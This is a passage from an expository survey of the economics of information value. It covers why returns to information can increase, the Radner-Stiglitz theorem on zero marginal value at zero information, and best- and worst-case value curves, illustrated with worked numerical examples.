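If the laboratory rents weights for 0.5 per kilogram, in the same units as its loss, its net gain from t kilograms is t²/(1 + t²) − 0.5t. This is 0 at t = 0, about −0.067 at t = 0.3, and 0 again at t = 1. A weight under 1 kilogram therefore costs more than it is worth, while a 1-kilogram weight just recovers its rent.

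A function is *quasiconcave* if no point on it is lower than both a point to its left and a point to its right. A function that rises to a single peak and then falls is quasiconcave, whether or not it is concave. The value of an experiment never falls as the experiment improves, so it is quasiconcave under every label, and the property is informative only after the cost is subtracted.

Chade and Schlee prove that relabelling amounts of information with an increasing function cannot remove a valley from the net gain, which is value minus cost. Suppose that amounts a, b and c are in increasing order and that the net gain is lower at b than at both a and c. An increasing function T keeps the new labels T(a), T(b) and T(c) in the same order. The experiments and their net gains don't change, so the net gain at T(b) is still lower than at T(a) and T(c).

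In the spring example, relabelling the weights 0, 0.3 and 1 by precision, as 0, 0.09 and 1, leaves the net gains at 0, −0.067 and 0. The value curve becomes concave, so the increasing returns seem to disappear, but the rental charge for precision n becomes 0.5√n, which rises extremely steeply at first.

For Chade and Schlee, the failure of quasiconcavity therefore depends on the order of the experiments, not on their labels. It arises whenever the marginal value of information at zero is zero, the marginal cost at zero is positive, and some larger amount of information yields a net gain.

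The condition on cost is essential, and whether it holds depends on the unit in which information is measured. If the laboratory pays a technician 0.5 per one-kilogram reading, evidence equivalent to a single reading with weight t costs 0.5t². The marginal value and marginal cost of t are then both zero at t = 0, but the net gain still rises to a single peak and then falls. A flat start to the value curve is a reason to expect trouble only if information sells at a roughly constant price per unit of the measure on the horizontal axis.

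### The unit on the price list

Demand makes the difference plain. At a price of p per reading, the laboratory maximises n/(1 + n) − pn. The marginal value of precision is 1/(1 + n)², and setting this equal to the price gives

n = 1/√p − 1

for prices below 1. At higher prices the laboratory buys nothing. As the price falls below 1, demand rises smoothly from zero, to 0.11 at a price of 0.81 and to 1 at a price of 0.25. (Demand for fractions of a reading makes sense if, say, the laboratory can buy a less precise one at a proportionate price.)

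A weight of t kilograms is worth t/(1 + t²) per kilogram, which is highest at t = 1, where it equals 0.5. If the rental price k is above 0.5 per kilogram, every weight costs more than it is worth, so the laboratory rents nothing. At exactly 0.5, it is indifferent between renting nothing and renting one kilogram. At lower prices it rents more than one kilogram, for example 1.2 kilograms at a price of 0.4 and 1.6 at 0.25, so no price per kilogram would make it rent half a kilogram.

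The usual rule of setting marginal value equal to price is unreliable here. At a price of 0.5 it has two solutions, t = 1 and t = 0.3, and t = 0.3 is a local minimum of net value.

Demand jumps as much as possible when information is priced per unit of correlation. Because r² is convex in r, the laboratory buys nothing above a price of 1 and perfect information below it. Demand is smooth again when the price is c per nat, and the laboratory then buys I = ½ ln(2/c) nats for c below 2.

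Each of the four constant prices sets a different schedule of costs for the same experiments, so the laboratory behaves differently under each. The practical question is therefore what the supplier charges for, or what the buyer must give up to get better evidence.

The appropriate way to count information differs between applications. Chade and Schlee tentatively suggest that counting observations is reasonable for a consumer learning about a product's quality, and less so for a firm learning about demand. In their example of a firm, sales are (α − price) × s plus noise, where s is the unknown strength of demand. At a price of α, sales are uninformative because only customers whose purchases don't depend on s buy anything. At a price t below α, sales are ts plus noise, the same form as in the spring example. The cost of information is the profit the firm loses in the first period by choosing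 a price for what it reveals. Chade and Schlee concede that economists know very little about how to choose these functional forms, although the choice can have dramatic consequences.

### Sample size is not a cure

The number of independent observations is an attractive unit because people can often buy observations one at a time. Measured this way, information also has diminishing returns in the spring example. Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013), in *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*, find the same pattern in several other problems with squared-error loss, including estimating a probability from yes-or-no trials with a beta prior and an average rate from counts of events with a gamma prior.

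In each of their formulas, the prior is equivalent to n₀ earlier observations, and n new ones remove a share n/(n₀ + n) of the initial variance. The value of n₀ is 1 for the spring and 2 for a probability equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For that probability, the first trial removes a third of the initial variance and the second removes another sixth of the initial variance.

Diminishing returns make it easy to choose a sample size in advance. If the cost per observation is constant or rising, Bikhchandani and Mamer's rule is to take the largest sample whose last observation is worth at least what it costs. If each reading of the spring costs 0.1, the laboratory should take two, because the third is worth only 0.083.

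The pattern can disappear when the decision changes from estimating a number to choosing between two actions. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) consider a company that tests changes to an online product and decides whether to launch each one. The payoff is the change's true effect if the company launches it and zero otherwise. If the prior is normal with a negative mean and the observations are normal, the value of a test is convex in the sample size up to some point and concave after it.

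For example, suppose the effect has a prior mean of −1 and a variance of 1, and each observation measures it with an error variance of 4. One, two, three and four observations are then worth 0.0020, 0.0098, 0.0180 and 0.0251 by their formula. The second observation adds almost four times as much as the first, and only the fourth adds less than the one before it.

A company with eight observations to allocate and many such ideas should therefore concentrate them on a few ideas. Testing eight ideas with one observation each brings an expected 0.016, testing one idea with all eight brings 0.044, and testing two ideas with four each brings 0.050. Sudijono and colleagues prove that the best size for each test is the one with the highest value per observation, as long as the company has enough observations and ideas. The same calculation set the laboratory's smallest purchase at one kilogram. *Paradoxes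 in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* describes a similar result for choosing the best of several alternatives, where it is often better to ignore some completely than to measure them all equally. The value in such problems is concave once each alternative has had enough measurements.

In *The Demand for Information*, Keppo, Moscarini and Smith (2005) call sample size the natural unit of information and work mainly with its continuous counterpart, precision. They find that with two states, the marginal value of information starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls, so demand can jump even if every observation costs the same. As the price rises, demand shrinks for a while and then drops suddenly to zero. By their calculation, the smallest amount anyone would buy costs, on average, more than 2.5% of the payoff at stake.

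Chade and Schlee give a general reason why diminishing returns are hard to guarantee. They show that, with two states, value is concave in the label for every decision with a smooth value function only if the posterior's expected shortfall below each threshold is also concave in the label. Many families of experiments fail this condition. Suppose that the prior is 0.5, that a weak experiment never moves the belief below 0.3, and that a stronger one sometimes moves it to 0.2. At a threshold of 0.3, the expected shortfall is zero for no information and for the weak experiment, but positive for the strong one. A curve that is flat and then rises is not concave, and stretching or compressing its horizontal axis cannot make it concave. This failure is typical of families with finitely many signals, because their most extreme posteriors move outwards as the experiments improve.

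### Increasing returns without end

In the examples so far, returns to sample size eventually diminish. *On the Economic Value of Signals* (Bagh and Kusunose, 2020) gives conditions under which the value of a signal is convex in the input that produces it, sometimes over the whole range. Chade and Schlee construct a simple case with normal observations.

A company chooses the scale a of a venture, which can be any positive number. In state 0 the payoff is 2a. In state 1 crowding reduces it to 2a − a². If the company gives probability p to state 1, its expected payoff is 2a − pa². This is highest at a = 1/p, where it equals 1/p. A company that thinks crowding has a probability of one half chooses a scale of 2 and expects a payoff of 2, and one that thinks the probability is 0.01 chooses a scale of 100 and expects a payoff of 100.

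The company can take n independent observations, each equal to the state plus a normal error with variance 1. If the two states are equally likely at first, then 1/p after the observations equals 1 plus the likelihood ratio, which is the probability density of the data in state 0 divided by their density in state 1. This ratio averages 1 when the state is 1 and exp(n) when the state is 0. The expected payoff is therefore 1 + ½ × 1 + ½ × exp(n), or

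1.5 + 0.5 exp(n).

Without observations this is 2. The first observation adds 0.86, the second 2.34 and the third 6.35. Returns increase at every sample size even though the marginal value at zero is positive (0.5), so returns can increase even when the first step has value.

The example needs payoffs without an upper limit. Each observation in favour of state 0 lets the company expand further, and in that state its payoff grows without limit as it expands. If payoffs have an upper limit, so does the value of information, and an increasing function with an upper limit can't stay convex indefinitely. Moscarini and Smith assume finitely many states and actions, so payoffs in their model have an upper limit, and the marginal value of an observation eventually falls exponentially.

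Even with a ceiling on the payoff, returns to information need not diminish from the start. Chade and Schlee replace state 0 with a state in which crowding is slight, so that the payoff is 2a − δa² for some small δ and cannot exceed 1/δ. If δ is small enough, the value of information is still not concave in the sample size. With δ = 0.01, perfect information gives an expected payoff of 50.5. The value given by the formula for the unlimited venture exceeds 50.5 before the fifth observation, so the value of further evidence to the limited venture must have begun to level off by then.

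## When a small amount of information is worth nothing

The machine buyer of the first section, who thinks the machine is good with probability 0.3 and gains or loses 1 by buying it, gets nothing from a test unless it is right more than 70% of the time. Write 0.5 + t for the probability that a test is right in either state, so that t is 0 for a coin toss and 0.5 for a perfect test. To this buyer, the test is worth

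max(0, t − 0.2).

Each percentage point of accuracy above 70% is therefore worth 0.01.

Whitmeyer explains that when there are finitely many useful actions, each is best over a whole region of beliefs. If the prior is inside one of these regions, information that moves beliefs only slightly does not change the best action, so it is worth nothing.

Adding an option can shorten the range of accuracy over which a test is worth nothing, without eliminating it. With the rental option from the second section (a gain of 0.2 or a loss of 0.1), tests are worth nothing up to an accuracy of 54%. Between 54% and 72%, the buyer rents after a pass, and each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.0013 to the test's value. Above 72%, the buyer buys after a pass, and each extra point adds 0.01. *More Nonconcavities in Information Processing Functions* shows that whenever the probabilities of the signals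 are linear in the index, as they are here, the graph of value consists of straight segments and becomes steeper where a signal begins to lead to a different action. Marginal returns can therefore increase several times, not just at the start.

### The Radner-Stiglitz theorem

In 1984 Radner and Stiglitz gave conditions under which the marginal value of information is zero at zero information. Their theorem, as Chade and Schlee restate it, has two assumptions and concerns a family of experiments with finitely many states and signals, indexed by a number t that is zero for an uninformative experiment.

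The first condition is that the probability of each signal in each state is differentiable at t = 0, so it starts to change at a definite, finite rate. The second is that the decision-maker has an optimal plan in which the action taken after every signal approaches the same action as t falls to zero, the action they would take without information.

If both assumptions hold, the value of the experiment divided by t tends to zero as t tends to zero, so the graph of value against t has zero slope at t = 0. A concave curve that starts with zero slope can never rise, so value cannot be concave in t unless every experiment in the family is worthless.

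The proof covers two reasons why the expected payoff could change when t rises slightly above zero. The first is that the decision-maker adjusts the action to the signal. The original action was the best one for the prior, so a small adjustment has no first-order effect, just as a small step from the top of a smooth hill hardly changes one's height. Economists call this the envelope theorem. The second reason is that the probabilities of the signals change. At t = 0, the decision-maker takes the same action after every signal, so the payoff in each state is the same whichever signal appears. The probabilities of the signals in each state add up to one, so any increase for one signal is matched by decreases for others, and the effects on the expected payoff cancel.

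This argument assumes that the action changes smoothly with t. The full proof needs only continuity. Take the plan that is optimal for experiment t, and imagine following it with signals from the uninformative experiment. The value of experiment t is then the sum of two differences:

1. the payoff of the plan with the real signals, minus its payoff with the uninformative signals;
2. the payoff of the plan with the uninformative signals, minus the payoff of the best action without information.

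The difference in line 2 is never positive, because no plan that responds to meaningless signals can do better than the best fixed action. The difference in line 1, divided by t, tends to zero, because the plan approaches a single action and the changes in probability cancel. Since free information never hurts, value cannot be negative, so value divided by t also tends to zero.

For example, suppose a forecaster reports a probability and is scored by the Brier penalty. The prior is 0.5, and the test is right with probability 0.5 + t. The best plan is to report 0.5 + t after a pass and 0.5 − t after a fail. Under this plan, the expected penalty is 0.25 − t² with real signals and 0.25 + t² with meaningless ones. Line 1 is therefore 2t² and line 2 is −t², for a total of t². At t = 0.1, this is 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01.

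The forecaster gains something from every test with t above zero, while the machine buyer gains nothing until t reaches 0.2. The theorem applies to both because it concerns only the slope at t = 0.

Most models of buying information have infinitely many states or signals, and Chade and Schlee extend the theorem to these models. With infinitely many signals, the change in the whole distribution of signals, divided by t, must converge as t falls to zero. It isn't enough for the probability of each set of signals to change at a definite rate.

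### Jumps in demand

Suppose the machine buyer can choose any accuracy and pays a constant price per unit of t. A perfect test takes 0.5 units and is worth 0.3, or 0.6 per unit, and every less accurate test is worth less per unit. The buyer therefore buys a perfect test if the price is below 0.6 and nothing if it is above 0.6. No price would make this buyer choose a test that is right 60% or 90% of the time.

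Radner and Stiglitz concluded that demand for information jumps as its price changes, and that nobody buys small quantities. Robert Wilson had already found an extreme case in 1975. According to *Expanding Multi-Market Monopoly and Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Behringer, 2021), the monopolist in Wilson's model can buy signals at a fixed cost each, and does best to buy either none or infinitely many.

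They also expected people to specialise in producing information. Suppose a dealer is offered two machines like this one and has enough inspection time for 0.5 units of t in all. Spending 0.25 units on each machine brings 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. Spending all the time on one machine and declining the other without inspecting it brings 0.30.

Markets can also fail to clear. If there is one buyer and the supply is 0.25 units, no price makes demand equal to supply. With two identical buyers and a supply of 0.5 units, a price of 0.6 does, but one buyer then gets a perfect test and the other gets nothing. Chade and Schlee list further difficulties from the economic literature. For example, when firms compete while learning about demand, a small change in a rival's price may make a firm's best price jump, and there may then be no equilibrium in which each firm settles on a single price.

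Sellers often serve customers with different budgets by offering a cheap, inferior version of a product, but this buyer would pay nothing for a test that is right 65% of the time. Bagh and Kusunose discuss the difficulties of pricing signals this way.

As the previous section explained, these problems arise only if the first unit of information has a positive marginal cost, and whether it does depends on what the seller charges for.

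### Ties between actions

The theorem's conclusion no longer holds if the buyer's prior is 0.5 instead of 0.3. Buying and declining then have the same expected payoff without the test, so even a slightly accurate test makes one better than the other. Buying only after a pass has an expected payoff of 0.5(0.5 + t) − 0.5(0.5 − t) = t, so the test has value for any t above 0, and its marginal value is 1.

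The probabilities of a pass and a fail still change smoothly with t, but the buyer's action does not. However small t is, the buyer buys after every pass and declines after every fail, so the two actions do not approach a common limit as t goes to zero.

Chade and Schlee show that the problem can remain even with a continuous range of actions. In their example, the decision-maker chooses a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a in one state and −a in the other. When the states are equally likely, every choice of a is optimal, but the slightest evidence for one state makes either 0 or 1 the only best choice. They avoid this by assuming that the payoff is strictly concave in the action, as it is for the forecaster. Each belief then has exactly one best action, which changes continuously with the belief.

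### Signals that are rare but conclusive

Strict concavity is still not sufficient, because the belief itself may jump. No bad machine passes the strict test from the first section. Let t be the probability that a good machine passes it. At t = 0 no machine passes, so the test is uninformative, but for any t above zero, a pass proves the machine is good.

With a prior of 0.3, an ordinary test with t below 0.2 is worth nothing to the machine buyer, but the strict test is worth 0.3t. The forecaster also gains from the strict test when t is small. Without information, the forecaster reports 0.3 and gets a penalty of 0.49 if the machine is good. A pass, which has probability 0.3t, removes this penalty, so the marginal value at t = 0 is 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.147.

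The probability of a pass changes smoothly with t and is small when t is small, but the posterior after a pass is 1 for every positive t, so it does not approach the prior as t approaches 0. Chade and Schlee exclude this case by requiring every signal to have a positive probability in every state when t = 0. A small change in the probabilities then changes the posterior only slightly.

### Readings whose range moves

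The theorem can also fail when signals are continuous. Suppose a gauge's reading is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1 if the machine is bad, and anywhere from t to 1 + t if it is good. A reading below t means the machine is bad, and one above 1 means it is good. Readings in between are equally likely in both states, so they leave the belief unchanged.

The gauge thus reveals the state with probability t and otherwise gives the buyer no information. Its value to any decision-maker is t times the value of perfect information, or 0.3t for the machine buyer. Chade and Schlee use this example to show why their extra condition for infinitely many signals matters. As t falls, the changes in probability are confined to narrower and narrower strips at the two ends of the scale, and the changes divided by t never settle into a stable pattern.

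This gauge produces the same posteriors as the mostly silent test from the third section, which announces "good", "bad" or nothing. That test has only three signals, and their probabilities change smoothly, so it breaks a different assumption because the action after an announcement does not approach the action without information. Two descriptions of effectively the same experiment can violate different assumptions because the assumptions concern the signals, while the value depends only on the posteriors.

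The first small amount of information can be worth nothing even when the range of possible readings moves with the state. In another of the paper's examples, readings near the ends of the range are rare. The reading y has density 6y(1 − y) between 0 and 1 in one state, and the same density shifted right by t in the other. A conclusive reading has probability 3t² − 2t³, which is 2.8% at t = 0.1, compared with 10% for the first gauge. This probability shrinks so quickly as t approaches 0 that the marginal value of information at t = 0 is zero for someone estimating the state under squared error.

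### Signals that improve too quickly

The spring laboratory of the previous section gains from even a small amount of precision, with a marginal value of 1 at n = 0. Its estimate changes smoothly with its belief, and no reading of its ruler is conclusive, but the differentiability assumption fails. A reading with precision n is equivalent to √n × s plus noise of fixed size. The graph of √n is infinitely steep at n = 0, so the probabilities of the readings have no finite rate of change there.

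According to Chade and Schlee, this is why the theorem does not apply to several well-known models, including Richard Kihlstrom's 1974 model of a consumer who can buy information about a product's quality. The consumer's prior is normal, and the amount of information is the precision of a normal signal. The first unit of information has value, and demand for information changes continuously with its price.

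### A condition on the experiments alone

Whether the best action is continuous depends on the decision-maker as well as the experiments. In *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, De Lara and Gilotte (2007) found a condition that involves only the experiments. If the average distance between the prior and the posterior, divided by t, tends to zero with t, then the marginal value at zero is zero for every decision-maker.

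Bounded payoffs limit the slope of the value function. The machine buyer's value function never rises faster than 2 per unit of belief, so no piece of news can be worth more than twice the distance it moves the belief. If the average distance shrinks faster than t, the value must too.

De Lara and Gilotte also show that the condition is tight. If the ratio does not tend to zero, then under general assumptions some decision-maker has a positive marginal value of information at zero. The ordinary test of the machine fails the condition, but it is not immediately valuable to everyone. From a prior of 0.3, it moves the belief by 0.84t on average, so the ratio is 0.84 at every t. The machine buyer still gets nothing from the first small amount of accuracy. But a person who gains 0.7 from a good machine and loses 0.3 on a bad one is exactly undecided at a belief of 0.3, and the test is worth 0.42t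 to that person.

### Confident, undecided and flexible

De Lara and Gossner obtain finer results by distinguishing three situations, according to how the decision-maker's best action behaves near the prior.

A *confident* decision-maker has a prior inside a region where one action is best. Information has value only if it can move the belief out of this region. An *undecided* one is indifferent between two or more actions at the prior. With two states, the value of information is then roughly proportional to the average distance that it moves the belief. A *flexible* one has a single best action that changes smoothly with the belief, and the value is roughly proportional to the average squared distance. ("Roughly" means that the value lies between two fixed multiples of the distance or squared distance. The multiples depend on the whole decision problem, not only on its shape near the prior.)

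The three-action problem introduced in the first section contains both the confident and undecided cases. Two actions tie at beliefs of 1/3 and 4/5, although a later passage in the paper gives 1/2 and 3/4. Suppose news will move the belief up or down by ε, with equal probability. At a prior of 1/2 the decision-maker is confident, and the news is worth nothing unless ε is greater than 1/6. At the ties the decision-maker is undecided, and the news is worth 1.5ε at 1/3 and 1.25ε at 4/5. The forecaster with the Brier penalty is flexible and gains ε². If ε is 0.01, the news is worth nothing at 1/2, 0.015 at 1/3, and 0.0001 to the forecaster.

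The same person can be in any of the three situations, depending on their beliefs. De Lara and Gossner consider someone deciding how much insurance to buy against the total loss of a valuable object. The premium includes a fixed fee, so a tiny policy is never worthwhile. If the person thinks a loss is unlikely, they buy no insurance, and slightly worse news would not change that, so a small piece of news is worth nothing. At one probability of loss, they are indifferent between no insurance and a substantial policy, and the value of a small piece of news is proportional to ε. At higher probabilities, they buy insurance and adjust the size of the policy to the risk. The adjustment is proportional to ε, but the gain is only proportional to ε² because the old policy was close to the best one.

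### How quickly beliefs start to move

These results show that marginal value depends on how quickly the belief starts to move as t rises from zero. De Lara and Gossner compare three kinds of evidence about a fact with two possible states. In the table, "finite" means positive but not infinite.

| Evidence | Confident | Undecided | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brownian observation for time t | nil | infinite | finite |
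| Poisson observation for time t | nil or finite | finite | finite |
| Belief moves by tᵃ, a below 1/2 | nil | infinite | infinite |
| Belief moves by tᵃ, a = 1/2 | nil | infinite | finite |
| Belief moves by tᵃ, a between 1/2 and 1 | nil | infinite | nil |
| Belief moves by tᵃ, a = 1 | nil | finite | nil |
| Belief moves by tᵃ, a above 1 | nil | nil | nil |

*Brownian observation* means watching a quantity that drifts at a rate set by the state, with continuous random noise added. Suppose the drift is 1 per hour for a good machine and 0 for a bad one, and the noise has a variance of 1 per hour. After a short time t, the noise is typically about √t, much larger than the good machine's drift of t. The belief also typically moves in proportion to √t, so its average squared movement is proportional to t.

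At a prior of 0.5, the machine buyer is undecided. Watching for a hundredth of an hour is worth 0.020, or 2 per hour, and watching for a ten-thousandth of an hour is worth 0.0020, or 20 per hour. The value per hour grows without limit as the time shrinks, so the marginal value at zero is infinite. With the same prior, the forecaster, who is flexible, gains at a finite initial rate of 1/16 per hour.

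At a prior of 0.3, the buyer is confident. An hour of observation is worth 0.047, but a tenth of an hour is worth only 0.00016, almost 300 times less, because the buyer would need an exceptional run of noise to reach the cutoff in such a short time. Such a run is possible, so even the briefest observation has some value, but the value falls so fast as the observation gets shorter that the marginal value at zero time is zero. Keppo and colleagues also use a Brownian model, and they found the same zero marginal value when measuring information by sample size.

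*Poisson observation* means waiting for separate events that occur at random, at a rate set by the state. Suppose a good machine produces an average of three flawless parts per hour and a bad one produces one. In a short time t, the buyer will probably see none, and the belief that the machine is good will fall slightly. But with a probability proportional to t, one flawless part appears and raises the belief from 0.3 to 0.9/1.6, or about 0.56. This is above the cutoff, so the buyer buys. The value is then about 0.3 × 3t − 0.7 × t = 0.2t, so the marginal value at zero is positive for a confident buyer.

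If the good machine's rate is two per hour instead, one flawless part raises the belief only to 0.46, and the buyer still declines. Two flawless parts would be enough to change the decision, but the probability of seeing two in a short time t is proportional to t², so the marginal value is zero. Poisson evidence is the only case in the table where the value function's behaviour near the prior does not determine whether the marginal value is zero, because a single event can change the belief by a large amount.

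The last five rows of the table describe the same experiments, which move the belief up or down by equal amounts with equal probability. Only the labels differ, yet the marginal value for a flexible decision-maker goes from infinite to zero. The confident column doesn't change, because experiments up to a certain size are worth exactly nothing there under any label.

### What the theorem shows about information

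The theorem is therefore about a particular combination of a decision, a prior and an indexed family of experiments. It does not establish that small amounts of information have no value in general. For the same machine buyer, with the same prior and stakes, the marginal value of information at zero is 0 for an ordinary test, 0.3 for the strict test, and 0.2 for watching the machine make parts.

A small experiment can still be useful when the marginal value is zero. The forecaster's gain of t² is positive for every informative test, so a forecaster who can get a little evidence for free should take it. The theorem matters to them only when the evidence has a price.

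Chade and Schlee consider the conditions for a zero marginal value strong, because these conditions severely limit the available experiments. But applied models of buying information often impose even stronger conditions, so the result applies to many of them. Even when the conditions fail, returns may still increase at larger amounts of information, as they do for the company with the unlimited venture in the previous section. Their proof covers only a single decision-maker. In a game, other people may respond to what somebody has learned, and the argument that small adjustments have no first-order effect does not account for those responses.

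The theorem also takes the family of experiments as given, whereas Whitmeyer gets diminishing returns by letting the decision-maker use the best experiment for each amount of information.

### Worthless improvements to an informative test

Radner and Stiglitz considered the marginal value of information only when the signal starts out uninformative. Bagh and Kusunose prove that the marginal value can also be zero when the signal is already informative. They use Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal's version of the envelope theorem, which works for any set of actions, and they allow several inputs to affect the quality of the signal.

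One of their results concerns a decision-maker whose best action without information is on the boundary of the feasible set. Suppose the buyer can hire the machine for any fraction a of the year. The hire brings in a if the machine is good and −a if it is bad, and organising it costs a²/2. If the buyer believes the machine is good with probability x, the expected payoff is (2x − 1)a − a²/2, so the best choice is a = 2x − 1 when x is above 0.5 and a = 0 otherwise.

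This payoff is strictly concave, and there is always exactly one best action. But at the prior of 0.3, the formula 2x − 1 gives −0.4, so the buyer would like to bet against the machine but can do no better than a = 0. Slightly favourable evidence makes the buyer less eager to bet against it, but the best action is still zero. The buyer therefore ignores all tests up to an accuracy of 70%, as in the all-or-nothing version. A test that is right 60% of the time is informative, but improving it to 65% changes nothing, so its marginal value is zero.

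The two versions differ at 70%. When the only options are to buy or decline, value starts to rise there at a rate of 0.01 per percentage point. When the buyer can choose the length of the hire, a test with accuracy q above 0.7 is worth

(q − 0.7)² / (1.4 − 0.8q).

This curve is flat at q = 0.7, so the marginal value is zero there too. A 75% accurate test is worth 0.003, an 80% accurate test 0.013, and a 90% accurate test 0.059. A buyer who owns the 60% test and tries small improvements one at a time would find each one worthless up to 70%, although an upgrade to 90% might be well worth its price.

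## The most and the least that a given amount of information can be worth

The buyer with the 60% accurate test gains nothing from making it slightly better, because that mechanic sells only tests that are equally reliable for good and bad machines. Another mechanic could sell a different test with the same amount of information. Even after someone has chosen a measure, a curve of value against amount depends on which experiment represents each amount, which is the third meaning of "parametrisation" from the first section.

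### One amount, many experiments

The first machine buyer has a prior of 0.3 and gains or loses 1 by buying. Let h be the expected squared movement of the buyer's belief, which ranges from 0 for no information to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for full revelation. The table shows how much five kinds of experiment are worth to this buyer.

| Kind of experiment | h = 0.03 | h = 0.06 | h = 0.12 | h = 0.21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
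| Best possible | 0.065 | 0.116 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| Strict test, which no bad machine passes | 0.058 | 0.109 | 0.197 | 0.300 |
| Full revelation with some probability, otherwise nothing | 0.043 | 0.086 | 0.171 | 0.300 |
| Test equally accurate in both states | 0.003 | 0.084 | 0.192 | 0.300 |
| Worst possible | 0 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.300 |

At h = 0.06, the best test passes half of the good machines and about 5% of the bad ones. The strict test passes 36% of the good machines, full revelation happens two times in seven, and the symmetric test is right 78% of the time. The worst test is the lenient one from the first section, which passes every good machine and three in seven of the bad ones.

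Tossing a coin to choose between the best and worst experiments with the same amount of information gives a third experiment with that amount and a value in between, so every value from 0 to 0.116 is possible at h = 0.06. Along the rows, returns diminish for the strict test, stay constant for occasional full revelation, and increase before they diminish for the symmetric test.

### Finding the best and the worst test

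The buyer's value function can be written as

V(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) = (x − 0.5) + |x − 0.5|.

The posteriors average 0.3, so the first term averages −0.2. The value of any experiment to this buyer is therefore the posterior's average distance from the cutoff of 0.5, minus 0.2.

The average *squared* distance from 0.5 is the same for every experiment of amount h. It is the variance of the posterior plus the square of the gap between 0.3 and 0.5, or h + 0.04. An average distance can never exceed the square root of the average squared distance, and it equals that square root only if all the distances are the same. The highest possible value is therefore

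√(h + 0.04) − 0.2,

and the posteriors that achieve it are 0.5 − √(h + 0.04) and 0.5 + √(h + 0.04). They lie symmetrically around the cutoff, not around the prior. At h = 0.06 they are 0.18 and 0.82, and at h = 0.12 they are 0.1 and 0.9.

As h approaches zero, the two posteriors approach 0.3 and 0.7. The best small experiment almost always leaves the belief nearly unchanged, but on rare occasions it raises the belief to about 0.7 and the buyer buys, so the marginal value at zero is 2.5 and not zero. The Radner-Stiglitz theorem does not apply, because the buyer still buys after the rare signal, rather than declining, however small h is.

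For the worst experiment, compare V(x) with 2x² − x. Between 0 and 1, V(x) is never smaller, and the two are equal only at 0, 0.5 and 1. The average of x² is h + 0.09, so the average of 2x² − x is 2(h + 0.09) − 0.3 = 2(h − 0.06). Since information can't have negative value, the lowest possible value is

max(0, 2(h − 0.06)).

Up to h = 0.06, an experiment can be worth nothing, because every posterior can lie between 0 and 0.5, where the buyer declines anyway. Above that, the least valuable experiment has posteriors of 0, 0.5 and 1. It proves some machines good and some bad, and leaves the buyer indifferent between buying and declining the rest.

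### Why the best-case curve is concave

Whitmeyer proves that diminishing returns hold in general if the decision-maker gets the best experiment of each amount. An experiment's amount of information is φ of its expected divergence, where φ is an increasing convex function with φ(0) = 0. In the simplest case, the amount is the expected divergence itself. The divergence can be any strictly convex function of the posterior that is zero at the prior, such as squared distance or the fall in entropy. Because the theorem involves only one prior, the fourth power of the distance is also allowed, although it isn't a valid measure in Frankel and Kamenica's sense.

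Whitmeyer calls the highest expected payoff from any experiment that contains at most a given amount of information the *efficient value of information*. To see that this value is concave in the amount, suppose one experiment is the best for amount 0.03 and another is the best for 0.12. In a third experiment, a fair coin determines which of the two to run, and the decision-maker sees how it lands. The resulting distribution of posteriors is an equal mixture of the first two experiments' distributions. Expected payoffs and expected divergences are both averages over posteriors, so the third experiment has the average of the two values and the average of the two amounts, 0.075. The best experiment for amount 0.075 must be at least as good. The same argument works for any two amounts and any biased coin, so the curve never passes below a straight line between two of its points.

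If φ is curved, the amount of information in the mixed experiment is φ of the average expected divergence. Because φ is convex, this is no more than the average of the amounts in the two experiments. The mixture is therefore still within the allowed amount, and the argument still holds.

When the limit on the amount of information is too low to give the decision-maker the full value of perfect information, the best experiment always reaches the limit. Whitmeyer shows this with another coin toss. If an experiment stayed below the limit, the decision-maker could do better by mixing it with a small chance of full revelation.

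With only two useful actions, the curve is strictly concave. For example, an equal mixture of no information and the best experiment of amount 0.12 contains 0.06 and is worth 0.10 to the machine buyer. Its posteriors are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. The buyer declines at both 0.1 and 0.3, so merging these two signals into one, with a posterior of 0.21, loses no value. The merged experiment contains only 0.051, so the remaining 0.009 can be used to raise the value above 0.10.

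Whitmeyer notes that with three actions, part of the curve can be straight. For example, suppose two states are equally likely and a person can bet on either one or abstain. A correct bet wins 0.6 and a wrong one loses 1.4. If h is at most 0.16, the best plan is to run a 90% accurate test with probability h/0.16 and otherwise learn nothing. The value is 2.5h, so returns are constant over this range.

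The marginal value at zero is therefore always positive in the best case, because a concave curve starts at least as steeply as the straight line from its first point to any later one. For the machine buyer, the line to full revelation has a slope of 0.3/0.21, or about 1.4, and the curve starts with a slope of 2.5.

Whitmeyer extends the result to a cautious decision-maker who has a set of possible priors and judges each plan by its expected payoff under the least favourable one, and calculates the amount of information at one fixed reference prior. The best-case curve is still concave, for an even stronger reason, because two separate experiments can each be evaluated at a different least favourable prior, while a mixture of them must be evaluated at a single prior, which can only help the decision-maker.

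### Why the worst-case curve almost never is

Now suppose that an adversary chooses the experiment, subject to a minimum amount of information, and the decision-maker responds optimally. With finitely many useful actions, Whitmeyer proves that the value of the experiment, as a function of that minimum, is "almost never concave". If the prior lies inside a region of beliefs where one action is best, some experiment puts all the posteriors at the corners of that region. This experiment contains a positive amount of information, but it is worth nothing because the action never changes. The worst-case value is therefore zero for every minimum up to that amount, so the curve starts flat and cannot be concave.

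The exceptions are priors at which actions tie. If the machine buyer starts at 0.5, the worst value is 2h, which rises from h = 0, and the best is √h. Occasional full revelation is the worst experiment at this prior and the symmetric test is the best, but at 0.3 neither is the best or the worst.

When the amount is the expected divergence, the coin toss also shows that the worst-case curve is convex everywhere. A mixture of two worst experiments has their average amount of information and their average value, and the worst experiment with that amount is worth no more than the mixture. The machine buyer's worst-case curve, which is zero at first and then a rising straight line, is an example.

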